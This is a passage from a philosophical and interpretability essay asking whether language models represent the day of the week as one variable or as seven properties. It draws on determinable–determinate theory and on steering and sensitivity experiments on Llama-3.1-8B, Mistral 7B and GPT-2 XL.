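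The third coordinate also allows a more general reader that is active for any day and inactive when the text concerns no day. It only has to test whether *h* is large enough. On a flat circle, no single weighted sum could do this. The seven corners average to the centre, where an activation with no weekday content would lie, so no weighted sum can be higher at all seven corners than at the centre.

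### Two pigeons

It might seem that only one of these descriptions can explain what the network does next. If representing Monday is enough to produce some output, representing a day of the week appears to play no further part in producing it.

This is a version of the exclusion problem in philosophy. The principle behind it, as Yablo states it in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, is that X is causally irrelevant to an outcome if factors distinct from X already guarantee that outcome. Yablo had argued in 1992 that the principle can't apply to determinables and their determinates, which are "guaranteed to be on the same team". They are not distinct in the relevant sense, because a determinable is something like a part of its determinate. Driving home is in this sense a part of speeding home, although it takes just as long and covers the same distance.

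The standard illustration involves two pigeons. Sophie pecks at anything red, and Alice pecks only at scarlet. If both see a scarlet patch, both peck. To say which property matters to which bird, Yablo uses a relation called screening off: *x* screens off *y* from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had *x* occurred without *y*. A cause must then meet two conditions:

1. None of its parts screens it off from the effect.
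2. It screens off anything that it is a part of.

If the patch had been red but not scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked. Redness therefore screens off scarletness and is the better candidate for the cause of her pecking. Alice would not have pecked at that patch, so scarletness is the better candidate in her case.

Jessica Wilson and Sydney Shoemaker explain the same cases in terms of causal powers. Red has the power to make Sophie peck, and scarlet has that power and also the power to make Alice peck. They hold that, in general, each determinate has all the powers of its determinable and at least one more. When Sophie pecks, red and scarlet don't make separate causal contributions, because they share the power that makes her peck.

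The two accounts can differ about how many causes there are. Yablo's conditions exclude scarlet as a cause of Sophie's pecking. Wilson (2009), in *Determination, realization and mental causation*, thinks both properties may be relevant to one effect, for instance if each belongs to a different system of laws.

In a network, Sophie's counterpart would be a unit that responds whenever the activation represents a day of the week, and Alice's would be a unit that responds only when it represents Monday. Representing Monday has the power to activate both units, while representing a day has only the power to activate the first. The angle reader is more like a bird that pecks a different key for each colour than like either pigeon.

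We can tell the three apart by changing the day at a constant presence and by removing it altogether:

| Change to the activation | Any-day unit (Sophie) | Monday unit (Alice) | Angle reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace Monday with Thursday | Stays active | Becomes inactive | Output moves by three days |
| Replace Tuesday with Thursday | Stays active | Stays inactive | Output moves by two days |
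| Remove Monday and put no day in its place | Becomes inactive | Becomes inactive | No angle to measure |

The first change is the counterfactual Yablo's test requires. Another shade of red is enough to test Sophie, and another day is enough to test the any-day unit. We don't need a patch that is red but no particular shade, or an activation that represents a day but no particular day.

Published experiments cover only part of this table. When Engels and colleagues swapped days, the model's answer changed to match, as we would expect if later layers use the day as a variable. But they replaced the rest of the activation with an average over prompts that all named a day, and at the centre of the circle they recorded only which answer scored highest. We can therefore learn little from their results about whether anything in the model responds to days in general.

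The test also can't show that the general property is a determinable. Yablo gives the example of a pigeon trained to peck at patches that are red and round. The patch's redness is clearly relevant to the pecking, although "red and round" is a conjunction and not a determinate of red. Similarly, an any-day unit could respond to one part of a conjunctive code that represents "some day" and "Monday" separately.

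Wilson's account excludes such cases by also requiring that the powers the determinate has and the determinable lacks do not make up the powers of any property. To apply this condition to the cone, we could set *h* to zero, leave the position on the circle unchanged, and see whether the effects specific to Monday survive. In the worked example, the Monday reader would then become active for Sunday and Tuesday too, so the position alone would not be enough to produce its Monday-specific response. But the angle reader would work as well as before. A network with both readers would therefore meet Wilson's condition for some effects of Monday and fail it for others.

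### Does the general property do any work?

Carl Gillett and Bradley Rives argued in 2005 that determinables don't exist. They appealed to Occam's razor to argue that we should believe in only as many properties as we need to explain what things can do. If scarlet already gives a patch the power to make Sophie peck, adding redness counts that power twice.

Gualtiero Piccinini replied in a blog post, *Do Determinables Exist?*, that on the subset view we count each power only once. When we consider all the relevant powers, we are considering the determinate, and when we consider some of them, the determinable. A follow-up post, *Do Determinables Exist? (2)* (2006), includes Rives's answer. Rives wrote that even if the powers overlap, the determinable contributes no power that some determinate doesn't already contribute, so we can account for all of a thing's powers by listing its determinates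 but not by listing its determinables. Piccinini was not persuaded, because he held that a whole and its part don't compete.

Rives's point about the list is correct, and it carries over to networks. Suppose each day activates its own unit and all seven activate the any-day unit. We can describe this with fourteen facts about particular days, or with seven about particular days and one about days in general. The shorter description is more convenient, but both predict the same behaviour, so its convenience doesn't show that the network contains anything extra.

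A network can encode both the variable and the seven properties without an extra component. In the flat heptagon, they share two coordinates, so there is no separate component for the variable that Occam's razor would favor removing. The cone does have an additional component, the intensity coordinate, and we can test whether it has effects of its own by changing it while keeping the position on the circle fixed.

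The argument also threatens the seven properties. *Causation and determinable properties* (Crane, 2007) makes this clearer by defending a strict version of the view that only the most specific properties are causes. Crane's height of exactly 185 cm makes it true that he is tall, over 150 cm and over 160 cm, so no further height properties are needed. If only the properties that make such descriptions true can cause anything, then being tall causes nothing.

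If only fully specific properties can be causes, then representing Monday causes nothing, just as representing a day of the week causes nothing. The next layer's calculation uses an exact list of numbers, and "representing Monday" covers a range of such lists, as "tall" covers a range of heights. Anyone who counts representing Monday as a cause therefore accepts that a property can be a cause without being fully specific, and can't dismiss representing a day of the week merely because it is more general.

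Crane doesn't deny that general properties are useful in explanations. "Someone coughed" can explain why a conductor stopped a concert without identifying the person who coughed. Similarly, "the unit became active because the text named a day" would show which changes to the text would have made no difference.

Whether it also names a cause depends on what causation is. Schroer's *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* describes a building that collapses in any earthquake of magnitude 5 or more. An earthquake of magnitude 5.4 strikes, and the building falls. If a cause is something the effect depends on, the cause is that the magnitude was at least 5, since the building would also have fallen at 5.3 or 5.5. If a cause is something that produces the effect, for example by supplying energy, the earthquake of exactly 5.4 can count as a cause.

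The Monday reader resembles the building because it becomes active at any product above 0.8, regardless of the exact value. Steering experiments measure dependence, so they can support the claim that an output depends on the day in general, but not the claim that the general property produces the output in some further sense. Schroer adds that on the dependence view there was never much of a problem, because an effect can depend on many things at once.

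### Is "both" too easy?

A more serious worry is that "both" might be true of almost anything a network learns. If any set of mutually exclusive alternatives can be called a determinable, then a network that learns such a set has learned both one variable and several properties.

The philosopher John Searle proposed a criterion in 1959 that blocks some of these cases. *A* is a determinate of *B* if and only if it meets two conditions:

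- *A* is a non-conjunctive specifier of *B*. It is more specific than *B*, but is not just *B* with an independent condition added.
- *A* is logically related to every other non-conjunctive specifier of *B*. For each of them, one of the pair must entail either the other or the other's negation.

Monday is a determinate of day of the week, because being a Monday rules out being a Tuesday, but yellow is not a determinate of "yellow or angry", because neither property entails or rules out the other. A wasp, for example, can be both yellow and angry.

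Searle's rule for levels works less well. It puts two determinates at the same level if neither is more specific than the other. The encyclopedia points out that this puts red at the same level as buttercup, a particular shade of yellow. It would also put Monday at the same level as "weekend day".

As the encyclopedia notes, the main criterion allows a determinable to be a disjunction, provided that the alternatives exclude one another. Dog breeds meet that condition if we ignore mongrels, yet Engels and colleagues count a one-hot code for breeds as several features. If exclusion were enough for a determinable, we could also call that code a single variable, and the dispute would be only about words.

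Comparability is a better test because it distinguishes a one-hot code from the heptagon of days of the week. In a one-hot code, a beagle is no closer to a basset hound than to a poodle, but on the heptagon, Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday.

Unequal distances are not enough, though, because the activations for "piano", "Norway" and "Thursday" are presumably at unequal distances too. The distances have to match an order that we specified in advance. Seven items can stand in a ring in 360 different orders, if we ignore the starting point and the direction, and only one of these is the calendar. If the ring is also flat and regular, each day follows from the two before it:

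Wednesday = 1.25 × Tuesday − Monday,

where each name stands for that day's arrow from the centre. The arrows for two neighbouring days therefore fix the other five. Arrows for two unrelated words would tell us nothing about five more.

This excludes arbitrary collections, but it can mislead us in both directions. A code with equal distances may still represent a determinable, since real breeds can be compared by size or ancestry even if a one-hot code doesn't reflect this. Some determinables may not have an obvious order. The encyclopedia's example is the question of whether the smell of pine is more like that of roses or that of violets. Conversely, Prieto and colleagues obtained a ring in calendar order from twelve separate yes-or-no features for the months, so the order doesn't show that a network uses the months as a variable.

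The subset view suggests that the determinates of a determinable must share causal powers as well as be comparable. On Shoemaker's version, a determinable's powers are those that all its determinates share. It is hard to think of a power that being yellow and being angry both give a thing. The powers shared by the days of the week would include activating a unit that responds to any day, if the network has one.

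Neither a shared effect nor an order specified in advance would be enough by itself. If a neuron happened to respond to "Monday", "piano" and "Norway", the three would share the power to activate it, but they would have no such order. An ordered set with no shared effects could be a by-product of which words occur together. The claim that a network encodes both the determinable and its determinates becomes substantial if the seven days meet both requirements and some later part of the network also responds to particular days.

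Llama-3.1-8B partly meets this standard. It has readers for particular days at its output, because a language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation with a direction for that token, and each day's name has such a direction. The swaps by Feucht and colleagues also suggest that the model calculates in the same way for every starting day.

However, these uses of the day occur at different places in the model, and the eight-dimensional subspace used for the swaps can hold much more than a circle. Nobody seems to have shown that a component that reads one day and a component that reads the variable use the same seven points. To test this, researchers could change only an activation's position in the plane of the circle, then measure the response of a unit that responds to Monday alone and the model's answers to questions about all seven days.

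## Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If a network stores the day of the week as one variable, that variable could be continuous or discrete. A continuous variable might represent the exact time of the week, so midnight at the end of Monday would lie about halfway along the arc from Monday to Tuesday. A discrete variable would have only seven values, with none on the arcs between days.

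The plots don't settle whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues noted that the days in their plots sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between neighbours, and any curve through the corners is drawn by whoever fits it. Gupta and colleagues ask for two kinds of evidence before we call the circle continuous. Some natural text should produce activations on the arcs between neighbouring days, and later layers should respond to those activations as they would to something between the two days.

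### Evidence for a continuous circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B can represent times between one day of the week and the next. They gave it phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for all seven days, and plotted the activations from layer 30 in the plane where the day names varied most. "Very early" moved each day towards the day before it, and "very late" moved it towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. They concluded that the model can put intermediate times where we would expect them on the circle of days.

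The shifts go in the right direction, but we can't tell how much they mean without comparing them with the effect of phrases unrelated to time. The plot also doesn't show whether the model uses the shifts.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft and colleagues intervened on the model instead. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the layer 28 activation at the end of each question. They averaged the activations for questions with the same correct answer, which gave seven points, one for each day, and fitted a smooth closed curve through them.

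They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output was a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words. They measured the distance between two outputs *p* and *q* as

*d*(*p*, *q*) = ‖√*p* − √*q*‖ / √2,

which is 0 if the outputs are identical and 1 if they have no possible answer in common. The outputs also formed a ring, because the model gave most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to its neighbours. Distances along the two curves matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99. Straight-line distances between the activations matched less well, at 0.89.

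The interventions replaced the activation with each of 50 points along the curve from one day to another. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line between the same two days, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. A reverse experiment started with a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting path followed the activation curve better than a straight line did, with an *R*² of 0.77 against 0.42.

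This is good evidence that steering works better along the curve than along a straight line, but weaker evidence that the points between two days represent anything. The order of the answers from Monday to Thursday is partly built in, because the curve passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. Halfway between Monday and Tuesday, the model splits its probability between two ordinary answers. Goodfire's *manifold steering*, a summary of this research, describes the outputs as seven clusters in a rough circle.

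The end of a language model also tends to produce smooth changes in probability. Because each word's score is a dot product with the final activation, moving that activation in a straight line changes the difference between two words' scores at a constant rate. Suppose Monday's score starts 4 points above Tuesday's and ends 4 points below it, and the other scores are negligible. The probability of Monday is then 98% at the start, 88% a quarter of the way along, 50% at the midpoint, 12% at three quarters and 2% at the end. The change would be this gradual even if Monday and Tuesday were unrelated features at right angles. Only a few layers remain after layer 28, so something similar could explain the smooth steering.

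### Steering at layer 2

Gupta and colleagues therefore steered much earlier. They expected the early and middle layers to represent the day as a concept, and the late layers to represent the word the model is about to produce. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, using 140 sentences made by putting each of the seven days into each of their twenty templates. They changed the activation at the day's name in layer 2 and measured the effect at the full stop, seven-eighths of the way through the model (layer 28 in Llama and Mistral).

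They chose ordinary sentences because a question about days forces the model to answer with one of seven words, which could make any representation look discrete. The seven day names together had 73.9% of the next-word probability at the end of the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used, compared with 2.1% at the end of the ordinary sentences.

To move a sentence about day *s* to position *u* on the fitted curve, they replaced its activation *a* with

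*x* = *a* + σ(*u*) − *c*ₛ,

where σ(*u*) is the point on the curve and *c*ₛ is the average activation for day *s*. This keeps everything that distinguishes the sentence from the average sentence about that day.

Equal movements around the curve had very unequal effects. The later activations and the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. A plot of the total change against the distance travelled looks like a staircase with seven steps. The steps became sharper in later layers, so the network produces them gradually, not only when it converts its last activation into words. The staircase became much smoother when Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 28 instead.

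They found the same contrast with the questions from the earlier study. Steering the day's name at layer 2 produced steps, while steering the end of the question at layer 28 produced a smooth change. The model had not yet computed the answer at layer 2, where a decoder applied to the end of the question recovered it only 12.2% of the time, slightly below chance. The decoder's accuracy first exceeded 80% at layer 18. So Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama's upcoming answer, whereas Gupta and colleagues steered the day named in the question.

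### Seven minima of sensitivity

The staircase could result from the particular path chosen, so Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly the model responds to small changes at each point on and around the ring. They computed the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each number in a later activation changes with each number in the earlier one. The square root of the sum of its squared entries combines the sensitivity to small changes in all directions into one number.

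Earlier studies found that a model's normal activations tend to lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect, and that sharp boundaries separate these plateaus. If the arcs contained normal activations, we would expect sensitivity to be low there too.

Gupta and colleagues took measurements at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre, out to 1.6 times the radius of the ring. In Llama, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring, like the spokes of a wheel. This fits the distinction between presence and value, since the distance from the centre varies along a spoke while the day stays the same.

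The strength of the pattern depends on the direction of the small change. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, measured on the ring.

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| At right angles to the ring, chosen at random | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
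| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The top row is strong evidence that the models switch from one day to the next somewhere on each arc. The other rows are more direct evidence about whether an activation on the arcs is unnatural. The differences in those rows are modest in Llama and practically absent in GPT-2 XL.

Gupta and colleagues considered whether the pattern might come from the day names in the model's vocabulary. Steering around the ring strongly changes the scores of those names, even where the model is very unlikely to produce them. When they excluded the names from the output, the effect became much smaller, but seven peaks remained. They found the same pattern in randomly chosen sets of words. The words that followed it most closely were not day names, and their output directions were no more similar to the day names' than a random word's would be. The day names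 therefore strengthen the pattern but don't fully explain it.

They also acknowledge that nobody knows what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. The fitted curve is only a guess about where intermediate activations would lie. If the model had a path from Monday to Tuesday that ran elsewhere, the points on the fitted curve could be unnatural even though the variable was continuous. To rule this out, we need to know where activations from real text lie.

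### Where the model puts the time of day

The most obvious thing to look for between two days is a time. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}.", using 22 clock times and all seven days. They recorded the activation at the day's name, by which point the model had already processed the time.

If the circle represented the time of the week evenly, each hour would span about 2.1 degrees (51.4/24), and a time near either end of the day would be more than 20 degrees from noon. The largest shift Gupta and colleagues measured was 6.3 degrees, with neighbouring days 44 to 60 degrees apart. Early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found, but phrases such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty" produced shifts of similar size.

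The model did represent the time, but outside the weekday plane. The activations varied most along a direction at 88 degrees to that plane, and their position along it depended almost entirely on the hour. Of the variation between the average activations for different hours, 99.8% lay outside the plane.

The small remainder might still have affected the model's predictions, so the researchers tested it by steering on 84 unfinished sentences, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They calculated the model's average predicted hour, counting 625 ways of writing a time, then moved the activation for the day up to halfway towards one of its neighbours. If the circle were continuous, this should have changed the time by up to 12 hours. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or 72 seconds, and a change of the same size in a random direction had a similarly negligible effect.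 But an equally large change in the direction that separates late times from early ones, excluding any movement along the ring, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

This is the most persuasive of their results because it combines evidence about where the model represents real sentences with evidence about its behavior. It also addresses Chris Olah's 2024 suggestion to test whether a model puts midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Llama apparently doesn't, at least in any way that affects the hours it predicts.

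In Funkhouser's model, Monday would be a region on a continuous circle, and nine o'clock on Monday morning would be a more specific determinate inside it. Llama seems instead to represent nine o'clock on Monday as a combination of two values, one for the day and one for the hour. The values belong to two determinables, much as "red and round" combines a colour with a shape.

### Days in ordinary text

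Time of day is only one candidate for what fills the arcs. Uncertainty between two days doesn't seem to fill them, as Gupta and colleagues also found, but something nobody thought of might. They therefore collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. They used about a third to find the weekday plane and the other 32,799 to see where activations fell within it.

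Activations for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their average, and the averages for neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart, so at first there appeared to be no gaps between the days. The earlier words might have caused this scatter by moving activations around the circle, as a continuous variable would require, or by moving them elsewhere in the plane for reasons unrelated to the day.

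To separate these possibilities, Gupta and colleagues replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days. This gave seven activations with the same preceding text. They then subtracted the average of the seven from each, which would remove any shift the text had caused in all seven equally but leave any rotation around their common centre.

After the subtraction, the activations formed seven distinct clusters in the same directions as before, and the typical scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 radii. The text had mostly shifted the whole ring, and sometimes changed its size, without rotating it.

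The evidence for gaps between the days comes from the plot, in which the seven clusters are visibly separate. The figure of 0.23 doesn't prove by itself that the arcs are empty, because if each day's activations were spread evenly over an arc reaching halfway to each neighbour, their typical distance from their average would be only slightly higher, at about 0.26 radii. Some of the remaining scatter must also be toward or away from the centre, since the ring changed size from one excerpt to another.

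This test shares a further limitation with the clock-time test. Every activation came from a token that names a particular day, and such a token may pull the activation towards that day whatever the rest of the text is about. A phrase that picked out a time between two days without naming either might behave differently. The word "weekend" seems to fall on an arc, since Engels and colleagues found it between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral. But a weekend includes both days, so its position isn't evidence of a day or time between them.

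### A discrete variable is still a variable

Together, these experiments are strong evidence against the idea that Llama's weekday circle is a continuous variable for time. The evidence on Mistral and GPT-2 XL is weaker because it consists mainly of the sensitivity measurements.

Llama's plateaus don't count against a discrete variable. The programme dial on a washing machine can turn through any angle, but it clicks into a few positions, and small deviations from them make no difference. It is still one dial with one setting at a time. The plateaus could work in the same way, by correcting activations that are slightly off so that later layers receive a definite day. We would also expect plateaus if the network had seven separate weekday features, each with its own detector. So the seven minima rule out a single continuous variable, but they don't favour seven separate properties over a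 single discrete variable.

However, seven isolated states would not meet Johansson's requirement of continuity or Engels and colleagues' strict definition of irreducibility. A position such as "40% of the way from Monday to Tuesday" would then describe the fitted curve but nothing the model represents.

### Quantities that do have values in between

Gupta and colleagues point out that days of the week may be especially likely to look discrete, because the calendar has no day between Monday and Tuesday. We should therefore compare them with quantities that have genuine intermediate values.

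Wurgaft and colleagues provide the clearest case, although their network was small and trained on a simple simulation in which a car has to build up speed to get out of a valley. The network learned to predict the next video frame from the previous frame and the driver's action. The car's position can take any value within a range. When the researchers steered the activations along a fitted curve from one position to another further up the hill, the predicted frames showed the car climbing smoothly through the positions in between. When they steered along a straight line instead, the car became blurred or seemed to be in more than one place, and then jumped to the final position.

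The halfway point on this curve produces a car halfway along, just as mixing red and yellow paint produces orange, but the halfway point between two days only splits the output between them.

Character counts are an intermediate case. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisted curve, with six dimensions containing 95% of the variation. Replacing the part of the activation in those dimensions changed whether the model predicted a new line.

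Character counts are discrete, but the model doesn't seem to separate neighbouring counts. Decoders trained to identify the exact count had a typical error of five characters, whereas a decoder can recover the day of the week almost perfectly from the activation at the day's name. A discrete variable can therefore behave almost continuously in a network if its values are close together compared with the noise.

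The view that each value has its own feature also fits the counts less well than it fits the days. Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary entries for the 150 counts, and each entry responded to a range of counts. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two entries were active, and their relative strengths gave the position between them. Gurnee and colleagues accept that this can be described as either a family of discrete features or a single curve.

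They also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, seems to use the whole curve in one operation. The model represents the line width on a similar curve, and the head rotates one curve against the other. After the rotation, the vector for a count slightly below the line width points in nearly the same direction as the vector for the width. The same rotation works for any width, so the head can detect that a line is nearly full without a separate rule for each count. The angle reader in the earlier example would apply the same kind of general rule to the days of the week.

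Not every ordered quantity has such a curve. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* looked for similar curves in three smaller models, for bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. Curves covered by overlapping features appeared when the current token alone determined the value. When the model had to combine information from several places or extract it from the meaning of the text, the arrangements were more complicated or had no clear order.

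*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) studied the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books from between 1950 and 2020. It recorded each date as a decimal, so that the middle of 1975 was 1975.5, and fitted a curve to the activations of Llama 2 7B at the end of each work's title. Steering along the curve influenced the release years the model gave. However, the method penalises sharp bends, so it partly assumes that the curve is smooth. We also can't tell from an answer such as "1975" whether the model distinguishes the middle of the year from the beginning.

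Colour should be a good test, but the result may depend on whether the model receives the colour in an image or as a word. De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoder-as-a-Probe* that two photographs of bananas never show exactly the same yellow, while the word "yellow" always enters a language model as the same list of numbers. The same is true of the word "Monday". Gupta and colleagues checked the effect of day names on the model's output, but the activations on their ring all began as one of seven fixed inputs. Some of the discreteness they found may therefore come from the words rather than from how the network represents days.

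In a related test, *MAxBench* (2026) steers a model with points from a fitted curve and checks whether the model always produces valid examples of the concept. The test would not distinguish the two kinds of variable, because a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday passes if the model writes about either day.

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Gupta and colleagues, or to have repeated their sensitivity measurements on colours, dates or character counts. Such a comparison would help us interpret the seven minima. If sensitivity stayed level along the curve for character counts, the minima for the days would be much stronger evidence of discrete states. But if it also dipped at counts that are common in the training text, the minima might only reflect which inputs the model has seen most often.

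## Can an activation represent a day without representing which day?

Every date falls on exactly one of the seven days of the week. If the same rule holds for a network's representations, an activation that represents a day of the week represents exactly one specific day. Requisite determination predicts at least one, and determinate incompatibility predicts at most one. The seven minima of sensitivity don't test either prediction, because Gupta and colleagues measured them on sentences that each named a single day. Testing them would require sentences that leave the day open or name more than one.

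### Three cases that look alike

Three quite different kinds of sentence could leave an activation without a clear direction on the weekday circle.

"The library has a new roof" doesn't concern a day, so the determinable doesn't apply to it, as with Johnson's plants without a corolla. The sentence is therefore no exception to requisite determination.

The sentence "The library closed early one day last week" leaves open which day it was, although the closure happened on a particular day. If the activation represents only what the sentence conveys, it represents a day of the week without representing which day, and requisite determination fails for its content.

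"The library closes on Monday and the museum closes on Tuesday" names two days. The two closures are different things, like the red and blue halves of a surface, so on Johnson's account an activation could represent both days without violating determinate incompatibility. It would also have to represent which day goes with which building. If it only added the vectors for the two days, the sum would be the same for a sentence that swapped them.

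An activation would violate incompatibility only if it assigned two days to one event. It might do so after the sentence "The library closed early on Monday or Tuesday", where both days are candidates but only one can be right.

Language models may seldom need to represent a day without representing which day, because they compute a separate activation for each token. In a sentence containing "Monday or Tuesday", the activation at "Monday" can represent Monday, the activation at "Tuesday" can represent Tuesday, and later tokens can use either. Each activation would then represent a single day, even though the sentence leaves the day open.

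### The speckled hen

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle raised a puzzle about seeing that shows how a representation can be less definite than the thing it represents. Suppose we glance at a hen with 47 speckles on the side facing us. The hen looks speckled, but it doesn't look as if it has exactly 47 speckles, or any other exact number, so our experience seems to leave the number out.

Nanay (2009), in *How speckled is the hen?*, compares two explanations of why we can see a hen with 47 speckles without knowing how many it has. Michael Tye says we see all the speckles but don't see each one. Fred Dretske says we see each one but aren't aware that there are 47 because we haven't counted them. Nanay thinks each is right about some cases and illustrates this with a flock of geese. From very far away, the flock looks like a dark cloud and we don't see geese at all. A little closer, we see dots but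 can't keep our eyes on any one of them, as Tye describes. Closer still, we can follow any goose we choose but don't know how many there are, as Dretske describes. If five geese are right in front of us, we see that there are five.

The two middle cases have counterparts in a network. After "the day after Monday", an activation might contain enough information to compute that the day is Tuesday before any part of the network has computed it. After "one day last week", there may be no particular day to compute. Decoding Tuesday from the first activation doesn't show that the network already represents Tuesday, just as a photograph of Dretske's hen doesn't show that someone has counted the speckles.

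In *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen*, Munton holds that vision starts from uncertainty and routinely picks up general information without anything more specific. Munton rejects the "pictorialist" assumption that makes the puzzle seem hard, which is that seeing works like a picture, where nothing can be speckled without having particular speckles. A written description can also be general, since "a speckled hen" doesn't specify the number of speckles. An activation has exact coordinates, but it could still work more like a description than a picture.

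If the principles fail for our representations of the world, they also fail for the world itself, because representations are part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jessica Wilson's point that features of experience are "also aspects of reality", and the same is true of activations. If an activation represents a day without representing a particular day, it has the general property of representing a day but none of that property's seven determinates.

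### Gaps and gluts

On Wilson's 2013 account, gaps and gluts (too few or too many candidate determinates) also occur outside the mind. The outcome of a future sea battle could be a gap, if the battle must have some outcome but nothing yet settles which one. The boundary of Mount Everest is a glut, because many slightly different masses of rock are equally good candidates for being the mountain, and each has its own boundary.

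In *Gappy, glutty, glappy*, Calosi (2021) works out that a gap breaks requisite determination, while a glut breaks the rule that a thing has at most one determinate. Neither case breaks the other principle, so the two weekday predictions can fail separately, and we should test them with different sentences.

A gap at one level also leaves gaps at more specific levels. "One day last weekend" gives a determinate at the level of weekend and working week, but none at the level of days. It can't give an exact time either, because by determinable inheritance an exact time on Saturday would also specify Saturday. Calosi points out that the two kinds of failure can occur together at different levels, and calls such cases "glappy". "Monday or Tuesday, at some point" would be an example, since it gives two candidate days and no candidate times.

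Defenders of gluts hold that a thing can have two incompatible properties only relative to something, such as the viewing angle in Wilson's example of an iridescent feather, or only to a degree. If an activation represented Monday to degree 0.5 and Tuesday to degree 0.5, the degrees would look much like probabilities.

Whether probabilities can rescue the principles is a question that philosophers of physics have considered. An electron's spin along a given axis is always "up" or "down" when physicists measure it, but on the orthodox interpretation of quantum mechanics it often has no definite value beforehand. Wolff (2015), in *Spin as a determinable*, examines three ways to describe this:

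- The electron has each value with a certain probability, as Funkhouser briefly suggested.
- It has both values, each relative to a different perspective.
- It has the determinable but neither value.

Wolff finds the third option the most promising, though not fully satisfying. The objection to the first is that the possible values of spin are up and down, and the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 are not further values. By including them, we only acknowledge that the spin is indefinite.

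The same objection applies to days, because "60% Monday" is not an eighth day of the week. We could instead introduce a determinable called the network's *belief about the day*, whose values are all the ways of dividing 100% among the seven days. An activation could then have exactly one value of this determinable while representing no single day. As with the 127 sets of days, this would preserve unique determination by using a larger space of values. But this choice has a testable consequence, because the network needs enough capacity to distinguish all those values.

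Another response is to deny that gaps exist. Calosi mentions a "sparse view", on which a quantum system without a definite value also lacks the determinable. He objects that a particle without a definite position would then not be in space at all. For a network, the sparse view would imply that the representation of "one day last week" has no more weekday content than that of "a new roof". This is an empirical claim, and it seems unlikely to hold for a model that can infer from the first phrase, but not the second, that an event fell on one of seven days.

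### Beliefs that a circle cannot keep apart

Suppose a network represents uncertainty about the day by averaging on the same flat circle as before, with radius 1 and Sunday at 0 degrees. Its activation is then the sum of the seven days' arrows, each multiplied by that day's probability.

If the probabilities are 50% for Saturday and 50% for Monday, the second coordinates of the two arrows cancel and the average is (0.62, 0). This activation points in the direction for Sunday, even though the network gives Sunday a probability of zero.

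Now suppose the network gives 62% to Sunday and divides the other 38% equally among all seven days, as if it knew nothing more. The seven arrows add up to zero, so the 38% contributes nothing and the average is again (0.62, 0). Sunday's total probability is 68%, and each other day's is about 5%. Two beliefs that give Sunday very different probabilities therefore produce the same activation.

When the days lie on a flat circle, some different beliefs must have the same average. A set of probabilities for seven days has six independent numbers, since the seventh follows from the rest, but a point in a plane has only two. A one-hot code keeps the two beliefs distinct because the average is the list of probabilities itself. The first belief gives 0.5 for Saturday, 0.5 for Monday and zero for every other day, while the second gives 0.68 for Sunday and 0.05 for each of the others.

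A code can distinguish the two beliefs without being one-hot. Any code with the symmetry described earlier consists of three circles, each with the days in a different order. On the first circle, both beliefs lie 0.62 of the way from the centre to Sunday. The other belief has the same position on the second and third circles, but the Saturday–Monday belief lies on the side opposite Sunday, 0.22 of the way out on the second and 0.90 on the third. If those two circles are small, the difference between the beliefs is small too, but it disappears only if both circles have zero radius.

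Llama-3.1-8B could in principle avoid these coincidences. According to Gupta and colleagues, its average activations for the seven days span six dimensions, so the flat ring in the plots is a projection of a shape that may keep all the beliefs apart. If we look only at the plane of the ring, we can't see differences in the other dimensions.

An activation that gives all seven days equal probability lies at the centre of a flat circle, as would one with no weekday content. An activation that represents a day without assigning any probabilities might lie there too. The cone's intensity coordinate could separate the activation with no weekday content from the other two, but it might not separate those two from each other.

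### Sentences about two possible days

Gupta and colleagues tested how Llama represents two candidate days. In their main set of sentences, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", they varied how strongly the wording favoured each day. The five levels ran from "always" for one day and "never" for the other, through "sometimes" for both, to "never" for the first and "always" for the second. Combining these levels with all 21 pairs of days, both orders and 32 endings gave 6,720 sentences. They recorded the layer 28 activation at the final full stop and measured its position in the weekday plane.

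If the model averaged the two days, an even split should have had the following effects on a regular flat circle:

| Candidate days | Predicted change in radius | Predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 10% smaller | Halfway between them |
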